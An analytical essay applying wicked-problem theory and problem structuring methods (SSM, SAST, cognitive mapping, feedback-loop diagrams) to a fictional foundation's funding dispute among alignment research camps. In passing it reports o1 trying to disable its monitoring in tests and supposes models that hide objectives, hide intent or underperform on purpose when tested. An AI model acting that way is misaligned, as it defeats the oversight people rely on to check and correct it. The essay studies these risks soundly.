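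Großmann acknowledges that the theorems describe the worst case, and that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. He does not call alignment wicked, and these results give no reason to. They show that alignment is computationally hard, which more discussion among stakeholders would not change. To prove that nobody can verify a property, a mathematician must first state it exactly, which people facing a wicked problem cannot do.

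Großmann's argument that alignment does not "compose" is closer to Rittel and Webber. He cites an experiment with models trained to follow the constitution that sets out how Claude, Anthropic's AI model, should behave. Organisations made up of several such models achieved business goals more effectively than single models but did worse on ethical criteria. A laboratory that corrects each model may therefore face the problem again when the models work as a team, and again when the team deals with people and institutions. Großmann concedes that none of the studies he cites established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. Still, if he is right that the problem reappears at each level, people have to decide at which level to tackle it, and an engineer, a company and a regulator could reasonably choose differently.

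### "Super wicked" problems

*Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems* (Levin, Cashore and colleagues, 2012) describes climate change as worse than wicked because it has four further features: time is running out, the central authority needed to address it is weak or missing, the people who cause it are also trying to solve it, and policymakers discount the future irrationally.

*Rethinking AI Strategy and Policy as Entangled Super Wicked Problems* (Gruetzemacher, 2018) was an early attempt to apply these ideas to AI. Gruetzemacher put AGI policy at the top of a hierarchy of problems. Problems of narrower AI, such as mass job losses and military use, came next, and he considered each of them super wicked in its own right. Ordinary wicked problems, such as holding algorithms accountable, were at the bottom.

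| Added property | AGI | Jobs lost to automation | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time is running out | Most experts expect AGI within 100 years | 47% of US jobs are at high risk within two decades | The US military already uses autonomous drones |
| No central authority | No intergovernmental body works on safe AGI | No intergovernmental body deals with mass job losses | The UN has held talks but has no dedicated body |
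| Those seeking a solution also cause the problem | Spending on AI products pays for further development | Limits on automation would hurt a country's economy | States want to perfect the technology before accepting limits |
| Irrational discounting of the future | People are unlikely to delay the benefits | Consumers and politicians favour short-term gains | Policymakers put strategic advantage first |

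Gruetzemacher called the problems entangled because each can make the others worse. For example, mass unemployment might bring to power a government that abandons earlier agreements on AI safety, and tiny military drones could spy on AI projects and steal from them. He added that identifying a desirable outcome for all of humanity is arguably another super wicked problem. This part of his paper is the closest to alignment, but it is only one paragraph long.

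The forecasts in the table are dated, since few people now would take "within 100 years" as a sign of urgency. The third property has held up better, at least for alignment, because the companies that build the most capable models also do much of the research on making them safe.

Gruetzemacher recommended a digital platform, open to all of humanity, for dialogue mapping, a technique that keeps a running visual record of a group's questions, answers and arguments. He did not build or test one. The proposal also does not clearly follow from the four added properties, which have little to do with how people define a problem. Two governments could agree completely on the dangers of military AI and still race each other because each wants to win. Gruetzemacher recognised this difficulty, arguing that everyone gains from cooperating on climate change but that not everyone gains from cooperating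 on AI.

Levin and colleagues proposed applied forward reasoning for climate change. They look for policies that will be hard to abandon once in place, drawing on research into how early decisions constrain later ones. A campaigner for an AI treaty might learn more from this approach than from a map of the arguments.

### The trouble with the label

Arrhenius and Roussos, in *The wicked, wicked problems*, published by the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, doubt that the concept is of any use. They call "wicked" a dramatic label with no clear conditions for using it and no clear consequences for research or policy. They argue that the list of ten properties mixes truisms, general features of decision-making and outdated points, and that the concept covers every societal problem if read broadly and almost none if read narrowly.

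Doker's article concludes that AGI has all ten of Rittel and Webber's properties of wicked problems, but it interprets the properties so loosely that this result is unsurprising. For example, Rittel and Webber meant by the absence of a stopping rule that planners cannot tell when they have finished. Doker applies the property to the technology itself, which might go on evolving without end or resist being switched off, and cites tests in which OpenAI's o1 model tried to disable its monitoring in 5 per cent of cases. Resistance to shutdown is a serious engineering problem, but it has nothing to do with whether people can agree that a problem is solved. Doker also writes that nobody had previously applied the theory to AGI, although Gruetzemacher had done so seven years earlier.

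Arrhenius and Roussos also accuse Rittel and Webber of relying on a caricature of science, in which problems are well defined and algorithms solve them completely. Natural scientists also face problems that are hard to define and solutions that are hard to test. Social scientists have learned a good deal about policy. Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee, for example, shared the 2019 Nobel prize in economics for using field experiments to study how to reduce poverty.

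This is a good answer to Rittel and Webber's claim that the search for a scientific basis for social policy "is bound to fail", but a weaker answer to the narrower claim that evidence cannot determine what the goal should be. A field experiment can show that a programme keeps more children in school, but not whether a government should spend the money on schools or pensions.

Showing that alignment is wicked, by any definition, would not show that PSMs are the remedy. Yearworth and White (2021), in *The Construction of Wicked Problems*, observe that the use of PSMs for such problems "tends to go without question" among operational researchers. They used citation analysis to look for methods from other traditions that address the same kind of problem, and suggest that the field should reconsider where PSMs apply. Writers on AI and climate change already disagree about the remedy. Doker wants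 regulation that adapts as the technology changes, while Levin and colleagues want policies that are hard to reverse, and neither proposal requires a facilitated workshop.

*The Wickedness of Rittel and Webber's Dilemmas*, by Vermaas and a co-author, goes further and argues that better methods cannot resolve wicked problems, because the dilemmas arise from the way institutions work. It recommends that decision makers treat public opposition as a chance to learn. The argument counts against any promise that a workshop will solve alignment. It is less of a threat to a facilitator who hopes only for an accommodation, though even an accommodation will not last if the institution cannot carry it out.

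The case for PSMs can rest on a simpler account of wickedness than the ten properties. This account, which Gruetzemacher takes from the policy scholar Brian Head, has three parts: complexity, uncertainty, and divergence in values, viewpoints and intentions. Complexity calls for better models, and uncertainty calls for more research. Only divergence is a reason to bring people together to work out what they are trying to achieve, and then only if they face a decision that none of them can impose on the rest.

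Suppose a foundation has to divide its AI safety budget by the end of the year. One trustee wants to prevent an AI takeover, another is concerned about biased software, and a third wants to fund public debate about who controls AI. They disagree about what the money is for, but they must decide together how to spend it. A PSM might help them, whether or not anyone calls their problem wicked. LeCun and Yampolskiy hold opposite views on controlling a superintelligence, but they have no budget to share, so they can go on disagreeing for years.

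## Methods that compare viewpoints and assumptions, applied to an alignment dispute

This section applies two problem structuring methods to a dispute among three camps of alignment researchers competing for one foundation's money. The foundation, its guests and their ratings are fictional, but Jha and colleagues describe most of the conflicts.

The foundation has $12 million to spend over two years. It convenes eighteen researchers, six for each of the three ideals of alignment. The reliability camp wants to reduce hallucinations in the models that people use at work. The social camp wants to investigate the AI systems that employers and police forces use, and to correct the harm those systems do. The takeover camp wants better ways to detect objectives that an AI system is hiding. Each camp's plan would cost $8 million, so the foundation can't pay for all three. Its director will sign the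 grants and has hired a facilitator with no stake in any of the plans.

The facilitator could use soft systems methodology (SSM), which starts from the camps' worldviews, or strategic assumption surfacing and testing (SAST), which starts from the assumptions behind their plans.

### Soft systems methodology: finding out

Users of SSM begin by drawing a "rich picture" of the people, structures, viewpoints and quarrels in a situation. Checkland and Poulter illustrate this with a new head teacher who must choose who provides school meals, while parents, pupils, governors and two rival caterers want different things. They prefer a drawing to prose because it lets people take in many relationships at once and point out what is missing.

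In the constructed case, the facilitator draws the foundation in the middle, the three camps around it and the AI companies at the edge, holding the keys to their models. The social camp objects that a single figure labelled "the public" stands for everyone else, so the facilitator replaces it with job applicants, residents of heavily policed districts and office workers who rely on chatbots.

Three written analyses go with the picture. Analysis One lists who caused the study (the "client"), who is carrying it out (the "practitioner") and who has a stake in the outcome (the "issue owners"). The foundation's director is the client and also an issue owner, but should not be the only issue owner. Checkland and Poulter recall a manager at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, saying that its analysts serve a decision-taker who legitimately holds power. Checkland and Poulter object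 that this excludes other worldviews a group could learn from.

The practitioner draws up the list of issue owners, which gives her considerable influence. Weaver, Herron and colleagues (2026), in *Declaring Worldviews in SSM for Sustainability & Community Learning*, warn that the quality of the resulting action depends heavily on who takes part and what they consider relevant. For instance, the foundation has invited nobody who wants to halt AI development, and the later steps would not reveal this gap unless someone present mentioned it. Critical systems heuristics, another systems method, consists largely of questions about such exclusions.

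Analysis Two records the group's roles, norms and values, and Analysis Three examines its politics by asking what "commodities" give people power. At one consultancy, Checkland and Poulter found that partners who had known the late founder outranked those who had not, and that only changes backed by his old colleagues were likely to succeed. Among alignment researchers, the commodities might be computing power, a reputation for having worried about AI early, or a friend at a company who can arrange access to an unreleased model.

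### Root definitions and CATWOE

Each camp next writes a root definition, a sentence that describes an activity from a single worldview. It has the form "do P by Q in order to help achieve R", where P is what people do, Q is how and R is why. Q has to be a plausible way of doing P. For example, Checkland and Poulter say it would be hard to defend defining a town's health-care needs only by asking patients for their views.

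The three camps might write:

- Reliability: reduce the errors that AI models make in everyday work, by testing them on common tasks and retraining them where they fail, in order to give people tools they can depend on.
- Social: reduce the harm that AI systems do to the people they are used on, by studying the systems in use and changing their data, design or rules, in order to stop AI from deepening injustice.
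- Takeover: find out which methods detect hidden objectives in AI models, by planting such objectives in some models and asking separate teams to find them, in order to keep future AI under human control.

These definitions are deliberately one-sided. Many researchers would accept two or all three, but a single model built to serve every purpose would make the conflicts harder to see. Writing out Q also exposes a weak point in the takeover camp's plan, because an objective that researchers planted may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

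CATWOE is a checklist for filling in what a root definition leaves out. Many users start with T and W.

| Letter | What it stands for | The takeover camp's answer |
|---|---|---|
| C | Customers: those who benefit or suffer | Everyone who would live alongside future AI; companies whose releases the tests delay |
| A | Actors: those who do the work | Researchers who plant the objectives and teams that look for them |
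| T | Transformation: what changes into what | Untested detection methods become methods with known success rates |
| W | Worldview: what makes the activity seem worth doing | A very capable AI could acquire an objective nobody intended and hide it |
| O | Owners: those who could stop or change the activity | The foundation; the companies that supply the models |
| E | Environment: constraints taken as given | A two-year budget; no access to the far more capable systems that the camp fears |

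The camp would probably have named the beneficiaries anyway, but C also covers victims, so the camp has to consider the companies. Under O, they appear again because they could end the project by withdrawing their models.

Checkland and Poulter add three measures of performance: efficacy (whether the transformation works), efficiency (whether it uses few resources) and effectiveness (whether it serves the larger aim). A headache pill can be efficacious because it stops the pain, inefficient because it costs too much, and ineffective because the headache was a symptom of something worse. The takeover camp can measure efficacy by the share of planted objectives that the teams find. It has no comparable measure of effectiveness, since two years of research can't show whether people will keep control of systems that nobody has built.

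The reliability camp can measure its success more easily. Jha and colleagues point out that it is usually simpler to check whether a model performs a fixed task than whether it avoids all the ways it could go wrong. In their example, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini hallucinated more than the earlier GPT-4.5, even though a developer looking only at mathematical benchmarks might have seen progress. A foundation that rewarded measurable success would therefore favour the reliability camp without having decided that the camp's ideal was right.

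### Activity models and the comparison with current practice

The group builds an activity model from each root definition. The model has about seven activities, arrows showing which depend on which, and a further set of activities for monitoring the whole. For example, the takeover camp has to obtain AI models before it can plant objectives in them, and it has to plant the objectives before the other teams can search for them. The group checks that every phrase in the definition leads to an activity and that every activity traces back to the definition. Checkland and Poulter call a model that passes this check "defensible" rather than "correct", because competent people may interpret the same words differently.

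Side by side, the three models share four activities and conflict over three:

| Activity | Reliability | Social | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose which failures to look for | Errors in everyday tasks | Harm to people affected | Hidden objectives |
| Obtain access to AI systems | Yes | Yes, including how organisations use them | Yes, including their inner workings |
| Have outsiders test them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
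| Report to someone who can act | Developers | Developers, regulators and those affected | Developers and governments |
| Reduce hallucinations | Yes | Yes, where falsehoods do harm | Only with countermeasures against deception |
| Train models to produce unobjectionable reasoning | Yes | No firm view | No, because they may learn to hide their intent |
| Publish the tests in full | Yes | Yes, so that those affected can check them | No, because developers could train models to pass |

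Some of the agreement in the first four rows comes from ambiguous wording, since the camps would want outsiders to test for different things. Jha and colleagues find the same ambiguity in the European Union's AI Act, which calls for "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" without distinguishing the ideals an audit might serve. The facilitator should therefore ask what each camp would do first in a test.

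The group then compares the models with what happens now. Checkland and Poulter consider the word "comparison" dangerous, because it suggests that the models are ideals and reality is deficient. They use the models as a source of questions, such as whether anyone does an activity at present, who does it and how, and who else could do it. The group can fill in a chart with activities down the side and questions across the top, though Checkland and Poulter advise against plodding through every cell. The group can also pin the models to the wall and discuss them, or write a story of how the work would go according to a model and compare it with how similar work went in the past.

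In the constructed case, all three camps have been negotiating separately for access to the same companies. The takeover camp got in through former colleagues, while the companies politely refused the social camp. The facilitator's useful question is who else could negotiate, because it leads the director to realise that the foundation could do so for everyone.

Checkland and Poulter also recommend considering a model of how unallocated resources are allocated, since nearly every organisation argues about this and seldom assigns it to one department. Such a model suits the foundation's problem better than any of the three research models. It would include an activity such as "move money if a project fails", and the director would have to admit that the foundation has no procedure for this.

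### The search for an accommodation

Checkland and Poulter think true consensus is rare and mostly confined to trivial matters. Their example of an accommodation comes from the British coal strikes of the 1970s. Union members went down the mines every day of the strikes to keep the pumps running, because a flooded mine is lost for good. The two sides were fighting over pay, but neither was prepared to destroy the industry.

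Checkland and Poulter advise facilitators to suggest possible changes and watch how people react, rather than discuss "accommodation" in the abstract. A change may concern structures, procedures or attitudes. Structures are the easiest to alter because someone in authority can do it by decree.

The eighteen researchers might settle on an arrangement in which the foundation spends $3 million on a shared office that negotiates access to models and organises outside tests. Each camp would receive $2 million for its own work, and the last $3 million would stay in reserve until the end of the first year. The reliability camp could use its grant to reduce hallucinations, provided that it measured the models' capacity for deception before and after.

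This would be a real improvement on three separate negotiations with the same companies, and the condition on the hallucination grant deals with an actual conflict. But a committee that wanted to stop arguing might have chosen equal shares without drawing any models. The camps can accept the arrangement, but that doesn't make it a good use of $12 million. If the takeover camp is right about the danger, $2 million is far too little, and if it is wrong, the money could have helped people whom software is harming now.

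The arrangement also has to last beyond the workshop. Weaver and colleagues observe that such projects often don't get past exploration, and that the conversations seem unconnected to what anyone does later. Checkland and Poulter acknowledge that the people who carry out a study often lack the power to act on it, and advise involving people who have that power from early on. In this dispute, that would include the director and probably someone from the AI companies.

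### Strategic assumption surfacing and testing

SAST grew out of Richard Mason's work on corporate planning. His *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning* (1969) proposed that a good planning technique should expose a plan's assumptions and suggest better ones, and argued that existing techniques often did neither. Ian Mitroff and James Emshoff helped him turn the idea into a procedure. Mitroff and Emshoff's *On Strategic Assumption-Making* (1979) argues that ill-structured problems need a very different method from well-structured ones, one that uses conflict and challenges people's assumptions.

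The Cambridge Institute for Manufacturing's guide, *Strategic Assumptions Surfacing and Testing*, divides the procedure into five phases: forming groups, listing and rating assumptions, debating them within each group, debating them between groups, and synthesis. Each group has six to eight members who get on well with one another but see the problem differently from the other groups. The foundation's camps fit this description. Jha and colleagues cite a citation study in which AI ethics researchers and AI safety researchers each mostly cited their own side.

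The groups meet separately at first. Members list the stakeholders in their plan and ask what they are taking for granted about each one. Ralph Kilmann, who worked on the method with Mitroff, tells them in *Assumptional Analysis* (2011) to write each assumption in the form that would most help their case, however ridiculous it looks. They don't ask whether it is true until later.

Starting from stakeholders works well for finding assumptions about employers or regulators, but it could miss assumptions about how neural networks behave unless a group lists the AI system itself as a stakeholder. The takeover camp might well do so, and the reliability camp would probably find this odd. The facilitator can avoid an argument over whether the AI system is a stakeholder by also asking directly what each plan assumes about the technology.

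Suppose the lists include these six assumptions, two from each camp:

1. Reducing hallucinations does not make a model better at deception. (Reliability)
2. Developers will adopt methods that make their models more dependable. (Reliability)
3. Employers and police forces will let outside researchers examine their AI systems. (Social)
4. More organisations will use AI next year than this year. (Social)
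5. Methods that detect hidden objectives in today's models will also work on much more capable ones. (Takeover)
6. Companies will build AI that surpasses people at nearly everything within five years. (Takeover)

Each group next imagines that the opposite of an assumption is true and asks whether this would matter much to its plan. People in the alignment debate spend a lot of time on the sixth assumption. But if such AI were fifteen years away, the takeover camp would still want its detection methods, and might welcome the extra time to develop them. Its members therefore rate the date as unimportant to this plan, though it would matter a lot to a plan for an emergency treaty.

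The group then rates the remaining assumptions for importance and certainty. If members want finer ratings, they can compare the assumptions two at a time and calculate weights from their answers. Kilmann's scale of certainty runs from 50/50, where an assumption is as likely to be false as true, to complete confidence that it is true or that it is false. An assumption that everyone knows to be false therefore counts as certain. He thinks such assumptions can be the biggest surprise, because people may have relied on one for years without writing it down.

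| | Fairly certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| More important | Developers will adopt methods that make models more dependable | Reducing hallucinations does not aid deception; organisations will admit outside researchers; detection methods will carry over to more capable models |
| Less important | More organisations will use AI next year | AI will surpass people within five years |

Kilmann calls the top right-hand cell the "critical region". Every camp has an assumption there, so none can claim that it alone has a firm foundation.

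When the groups come together, a spokesperson for each presents its grid, and the others may ask only for clarification until the open debate begins. The social camp soon gives up its assumption, since the AI companies have already refused it access and police forces have little reason to be more welcoming. It now assumes only that some public bodies will open their systems if a grant pays for the staff time. The reliability camp defends its assumption about deception against the takeover camp's attacks, but neither camp has data to support its position.

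In *Problem Defining and the Consulting Process*, Kilmann and Mitroff (1979) hand the synthesis to a smaller group with one or two representatives from each side. According to the University of Udine's *Dialectical Approach*, the participants either rework competing assumptions until both sides accept them or devise simple tests to decide between them. In the Institute for Manufacturing's version, assumptions that remain in dispute go into a "planning book", which lists the critical issues, what people know about them and what research could add. The foundation's book would propose two main studies. One would compare models before and after training that reduces hallucinations. In the other, researchers would develop detection methods on a weak model and try them, unchanged, on a stronger one.

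A synthesis group can also notice what the separate groups overlooked. Kilmann describes a nine-hour workshop in which he divided twenty specialists in organisational change into three groups: experts on personnel, on formal structure, and on culture and working relationships. The groups' lists of stakeholders overlapped by about 95 per cent. But the synthesis group concluded that each specialty assumed the other two had already done their work. The personnel experts, for example, assumed that the organisation had a healthy culture and well-designed departments.

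The three alignment camps may be making similar assumptions, each taking for granted that a problem another camp worries about will not arise. The reliability camp trusts its test scores, so it assumes that the model is not hiding anything from the testers. The social camp mostly blames biased data and powerful users, so it assumes that the AI will keep doing what its operators tell it. The takeover camp wants to keep AI under human control, so it assumes that the people in control will use it decently. Each camp therefore has a reason to want the other two to succeed, even if it would rather not fund them.

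### Whether these methods can settle a factual question

The foundation can't use the three activity models to find out whether reducing hallucinations makes deception easier. Checkland and Poulter would agree, since they insist that their models never describe the real world. They also separate the unique human features of a situation from its logic. For example, managers can use an algorithm from the 1960s to work out where a new warehouse should go, given the shape of the market, but human judgements that are far from rational may still decide where it ends up.

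This is a fair reply, but it leaves a problem for the alignment dispute. In SSM, the belief that an AI could hide its objectives goes under W, as something that makes an activity worth doing, and the group builds on it without checking whether it is true. The group would treat the opposite belief the same way. This even-handedness makes sense when worldviews rest on different values, such as whether prisons are for punishment or rehabilitation, but if one worldview rests on a false prediction, the group may end up accommodating an error.

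SAST makes more use of evidence because its users rate how certain each assumption is and look for data on the doubtful ones. The ratings are still opinions, and a group of like-minded people may rate an assumption as certain because nobody present has ever doubted it. Kilmann also encourages participants to see assumptions as attributes of stakeholders, and to realise that they can make any conclusion they want come true by influencing those stakeholders. That may work on a police force reluctant to open its records, but it is bad advice about a neural network, because changing someone's mind will not make the network safer.

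An obvious response is to skip the workshop and run the experiment. Mitroff and Bonoma (1978), in *Psychological Assumptions, Experimentation, and Real World Problems*, explain why that might not end the argument. In the simple view of testing, a hypothesis H implies an observation O, so if O fails to appear, H is false. The French physicist and historian of science Pierre Duhem pointed out that scientists never test H alone. They test it together with background assumptions A₁, A₂ and so on:

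(H and A₁ and A₂ and …) → O

If O fails to appear, at least one item in the brackets is false, but the experiment doesn't reveal which.

Suppose the foundation pays to compare models before and after the hallucination training. The reliability camp predicts that both versions will score the same on a test of deception. If the retrained version deceives more, that camp can say that the test counted role-play as lying. If the scores are the same, the takeover camp can say that the model recognised the test and underperformed on purpose. Jha and colleagues propose research on a closely related question: whether models that understand their own situation better are also more capable of underperforming on purpose.

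Mitroff and Bonoma would keep experiments, but they argue that an experiment is only as strong as people's ability to examine and challenge its assumptions, so researchers also need a method for doing that. Under this approach, the foundation would debate the deception test before anyone runs it, and might add a check on whether the model can tell a test from ordinary use.

However, they go too far in accepting that scientists may keep pursuing a favourite hypothesis until their opponents prove that no additional assumption could save it. Almost nobody could prove this, so neither camp would have to give way. The foundation must release its reserve after a year, whether or not the camps are satisfied. It could ask them to agree beforehand which result would move the money, so that explaining away that result later would at least be more embarrassing.

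Experimenters can also pick the wrong question. Kilmann and Mitroff call solving the wrong problem a "Type III error" and illustrate it with a hotel whose guests complained about waiting for the lifts. An engineer proposed installing faster lifts or more of them, which would have been very expensive. A psychologist suspected that the guests were bored and suggested putting mirrors beside the doors. The manager installed the mirrors, and the complaints stopped.

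The story shows the value of consulting more than one profession, but it is a less reassuring guide to AI safety. The mirrors solved the problem because the problem was the guests' annoyance. If the lifts had been slow because a cable was fraying, the mirrors would have hidden the danger. A debate over how to define a problem also needs someone to check for underlying faults.

### Whether structured opposition entrenches the camps

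SAST seems likely to make people more committed to their positions, because it groups them with allies, has them build the strongest case for their plan and then has them defend it against rivals. Kilmann and Mitroff say they use groups partly because groups generate commitment to their own viewpoints. They concede that synthesis is probably the hardest step, but maintain that groups can resolve their differences "under the right climate and setting".

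A competition for $12 million is probably not that setting. In a blog post on the method, *Strategic Assumption Surfacing and Testing (SAST)*, CSL4D (2019) notes that participants may be unwilling to reveal their assumptions. Kilmann agrees that people often suppress assumptions that belong in the critical region because these would show others where their argument is weak. A camp that admits its central assumption is as likely to be false as true may reasonably expect to lose money for it. The foundation could reduce this fear by guaranteeing each camp its $2 million before the workshop and putting only the reserve up for debate.

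The procedure has some safeguards. At first it allows only clarifying questions, so each camp can present its case before the others attack it, and the representatives who write the synthesis work away from most of their allies. But the Institute for Manufacturing lists among the principles of SAST the premise that participants can unify the results of the debate, which would fall among the important and uncertain assumptions on the method's own grid.

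SSM is less adversarial, since people question models and nobody has to win. Checkland and Poulter claim only that entrenched positions "may shift" as worldviews come into the open. Kilmann makes the stronger claim that his twenty experts fundamentally changed how they saw organisational change, but he acknowledges that he has no conventional scientific results to support it, and his experts had no grants at stake.

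When controlled experiments on this kind of structured debate produced unfavourable results, Mitroff and Mason replied that the experimenters had not applied the method properly. According to Richard Cosier, one of the experimenters, in *Further Thoughts on Dialectical Inquiry* (1981), they added that policy and planning are largely metaphysical and beyond the reach of traditional experiments. Cosier insisted that the field needs controlled experiments. The complaint about the setup may have been justified, but Duhem's argument lets anyone defend a favourite hypothesis in this way.

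The disagreement has continued since that exchange. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviews 52 studies and finds that those from real organisations support debate between rival plans, while the experiments favour devil's advocacy, in which someone criticises a plan without having to propose another. Because a devil's advocate has no plan to defend, a foundation worried about entrenchment might start by appointing one for each proposal.

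## Methods that map causes and compare commitments, applied to the same dispute

The foundation could instead use strategic options development and analysis (SODA), which starts from how one person reasons, or group model building, which starts from feedback loops. The strategic choice approach and robustness analysis start from the decisions somebody has to make. Suppose the three camps have not agreed on any arrangement and the $12 million is still unspent.

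### Mapping one person's reasoning

Colin Eden, a management scientist, began developing SODA at Bath University in the 1980s. The facilitator records each interview as a cognitive map, a causal map of one person's views in which the arrows run from means to ends. In the hour-long interviews that Rouwette and Franco describe, the interviewer planned to spend 15 minutes each on the issues that worried the interviewee, why they mattered, what anyone could do about them, and checking the map.

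In *Getting Started with Cognitive Mapping*, Ackermann, Eden and Cropper advise keeping each statement to ten or twelve words of the interviewee's own language and phrasing it as an action. They tell mappers to avoid "need", "ought" and "must", which can make a means look like a goal. A manager who says "we need a new computer to sort production problems" probably doesn't want a computer for its own sake.

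Many statements have two sides, separated by three dots that mean "rather than". In one example, a manager is deciding whether to "centralise our service at Leeds … open local offices". If an interviewee gives only one side, the interviewer asks for the other.

The second side is useful in the alignment dispute because people can use the same words to reject different things. Suppose the facilitator interviews a reliability researcher and a takeover researcher, who both want outsiders to test AI models:

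- Reliability: have outsiders test the models … leave it to our own overworked staff
- Takeover: have outsiders test the models … trust a company to report that its product is dangerous

On a questionnaire, the reliability researcher and the takeover researcher would both have ticked "yes" to outside testing. But the reliability researcher would be happy with a contractor that the developer hires, while the takeover researcher would object because such a contractor has a reason to please its client.

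Arrows can carry signs, which The Open University's *Diagramming for development 2* explains. A plus sign means that the first side of one statement leads to the first side of the next, and the second side to the second. A minus sign means that the sides cross over, so that the first side of one leads to the second side of the next. The takeover researcher's map might include this chain:

1. retrain models on their errors … release them as they are
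2. (+) models understand their own situation … models have little idea of it
3. (−) testers catch deceptive models … deceptive models pass the tests
4. (+) people keep control of AI … people lose control of AI

Retraining gives the models a better understanding of their situation. The minus sign means that this understanding lets deceptive models pass, and people lose control. The reliability researcher's map might start from the same statement about retraining but lead through only plus signs to "people can depend on AI at work … people have to check everything".

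### Merging the maps

The facilitator next combines the individual maps. Rouwette and Franco describe how one facilitator did this for a committee trying to reduce teenage pregnancy in Newham, a London borough. He interviewed eight people and grouped their statements by topic to find where the maps could join. The combined map had nine themes, such as funding and sex education. Where possible, he interviewed the most powerful people first, so that anything he used to prompt later interviewees came from them. This may have let the powerful set the agenda for everyone else. The foundation's facilitator could decide the interview order by drawing lots instead.

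On the foundation's merged map, the statement about retraining appears once, with one chain of arrows leading to dependable tools and another leading to a loss of control. Neither researcher has to deny the other's chain. They disagree about particular links, such as whether retraining gives a model a better understanding of its situation, which researchers could test.

The facilitator should keep the two statements about outside testing apart, because combining them would suggest an agreement that doesn't exist. She has a lot of discretion. Ackermann and colleagues concede that there is "no definitive map" of what someone has said, and that different mappers will produce different maps. They also recommend presenting the merged map anonymously, so that the group judges ideas on merit and not by their proponent's status. But alignment is a small field, and a phrase like "hidden objectives"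 might reveal who said it.

The facilitator decides what to discuss first by looking for "busy nodes", statements with many arrows going in and out. The busiest might be "get access to the companies' models … test only what they release". Arrows could lead to it from "negotiate together" and "use former colleagues", and from it to each of the three research plans. Rouwette and Franco also have the facilitator look for "potent" options, which help with many goals. "Negotiate together" has only one arrow going out, so it isn't central, but it is potent because that arrow leads through access to what all three camps want.

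The number of arrows linked to a statement partly reflects how much people have talked about its subject. "An AI copies itself to computers nobody controls" might have one arrow in and one out but still be the worst outcome on the map. Rouwette and Franco have the group rate the central statements for significance, but this doesn't help a statement that isn't among them. Ackermann and colleagues advise asking why a statement is isolated before tidying it up, which gives neglected ideas some protection.

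Tosunlu, Guillaume and Tsoukiàs (2023), in *Conflict Transformation and management. From Cognitive Maps to Value Trees*, doubt that a single shared map suits a severe conflict, in which the parties may not even accept that they should talk. They would draw a separate map for each party. They also argue that cognitive maps describe how people see a problem without suggesting anything new to do about it, so they turn each map into a value tree, a hierarchy of what that party cares about, and use it to look for new options. They applied this method to the Kurdish-Turkish conflict and report that it produced new alternatives for each perspective, though getting either side to accept an alternative is much harder than producing one.

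Their complaint is fair about a map by itself. But in the full procedure that Rouwette and Franco describe, the group then proposes solutions and votes on them with stickers, blue for impact and green for practicality. The advice about separate maps seems right for researchers who think that AI companies should not exist, but less so for the foundation's eighteen guests, who have agreed to meet.

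### Diagrams of feedback loops

Group model building grew out of system dynamics, a simulation method that Jay Forrester developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1950s. Rouwette and Franco recommend six to fifteen participants, so each camp would send at most five people. The participants sit in a semicircle facing a screen while the facilitator runs the discussion and a second person draws.

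The group first picks a problem variable, something that can rise or fall, and plots it over time. Members then write down other variables that might matter. They add arrows on a screen one at a time, first for the causes of the problem and then for its effects. Everyone must agree to an arrow before it is added.

These arrows also have signs, but they mean something different from the signs on a two-sided cognitive map. A positive link means that two variables change in the same direction, and a negative link means that they change in opposite directions. When the arrows form a closed loop, the group can find the loop's sign by multiplying the signs of its links.

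Suppose the group chooses "AI incidents" as its problem variable and draws this loop:

| Link | Sign | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents → regulation | + | More incidents lead to more rules |
| Regulation → speed of deployment | − | More rules slow companies down |
| Speed of deployment → incidents | + | Slower deployment means fewer incidents |

The last link is positive because both variables fall together. The product of the signs is (+1) × (−1) × (+1) = −1, so this is a balancing loop, in which a rise in incidents leads to a later fall. Multiplying the signs works because each negative link reverses the direction of change, so an odd number of them turns a rise into a fall.

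The second loop concerns two rival developers, X and Y. When X releases models faster, Y spends less time on testing (−), which lets Y release faster (−). X then cuts its own testing (−) and releases faster still (−). The four negative links multiply to +1, so the loop is reinforcing and amplifies a change in either direction. If X spent longer on testing, Y would be under less pressure and might do the same.

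Such diagrams are most useful when participants each know only part of a loop. Rouwette and Franco give an example from a project for the Dutch Ministry of Justice. The prison service was short of cells, so from 2000 it released some prisoners after serving 90 per cent of their sentences, and from 2003 after 70 per cent. A judge learned of the policy when he recognised a suspect who had recently been sent to prison. He foresaw that judges would respond by passing longer sentences, which would fill the cells again. The prison service and the judges had each found a sensible local solution, but the two solutions worked against each other.

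The alignment camps would run into trouble earlier, when choosing the problem variable. The reliability camp could plot the share of answers that contain errors, and the social camp could plot complaints about software that police forces use. The camp that fears an AI takeover has no past takeovers to plot, although Rouwette and Franco allow a group to sketch the future it fears instead. All three camps would accept "incidents", because the word covers an invented legal citation, a wrongful arrest and a model that escapes its developers' control. But regulators might respond to the wrongful arrest with a rule on facial recognition, which would do nothing about the escape. The facilitator would do better to split "incidents" into three variables and ask which incidents lead to which rules.

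The takeover camp would also object that the balancing loop has no chance to take effect if the first serious incident is irreversible.

The group also can't tell from the drawing which loop will dominate. System dynamics modellers hold that people cannot work out in their heads how several loops behave together, so they replace the arrows with equations and simulate them. In Rouwette and Franco's simplest example, a shop has 50 items in stock and a target of 100, and deliveries in each period equal a fifth of the gap. Over the first three periods, the stock rises from 50 to 60, then 68, then 74.4.

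Nobody has a comparable figure for how much regulation an incident produces. The Dutch researcher Jac Vennix compared a computer model to an extra participant who knows only what the group has told him but is perfectly consistent about it. A model built for the foundation would mostly calculate the consequences of guesses. For this reason, some modellers question whether simulation adds much when important variables are hard to quantify.

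A group can still check individual arrows against evidence. In a project on child protection, team members said that professionals were leaving because of paperwork, and the modellers compared this claim with exit interviews. Whether a group does this depends partly on what it wants the model for. Rouwette and Franco explain that a model meant to record the group's shared view is valid when it represents that view well. By that standard, a diagram on which all three camps agreed would be valid even if they were all wrong about how regulators behave.

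At the end, the group separates the variables it can control from those it wants to change. The foundation controls neither regulation nor release dates. It could pay for a public record of incidents, so that regulators learn about them sooner, or for tests that take days instead of months. Quicker tests would weaken the reinforcing loop, because X and Y would gain less time by skipping them.

### Choosing what to decide now

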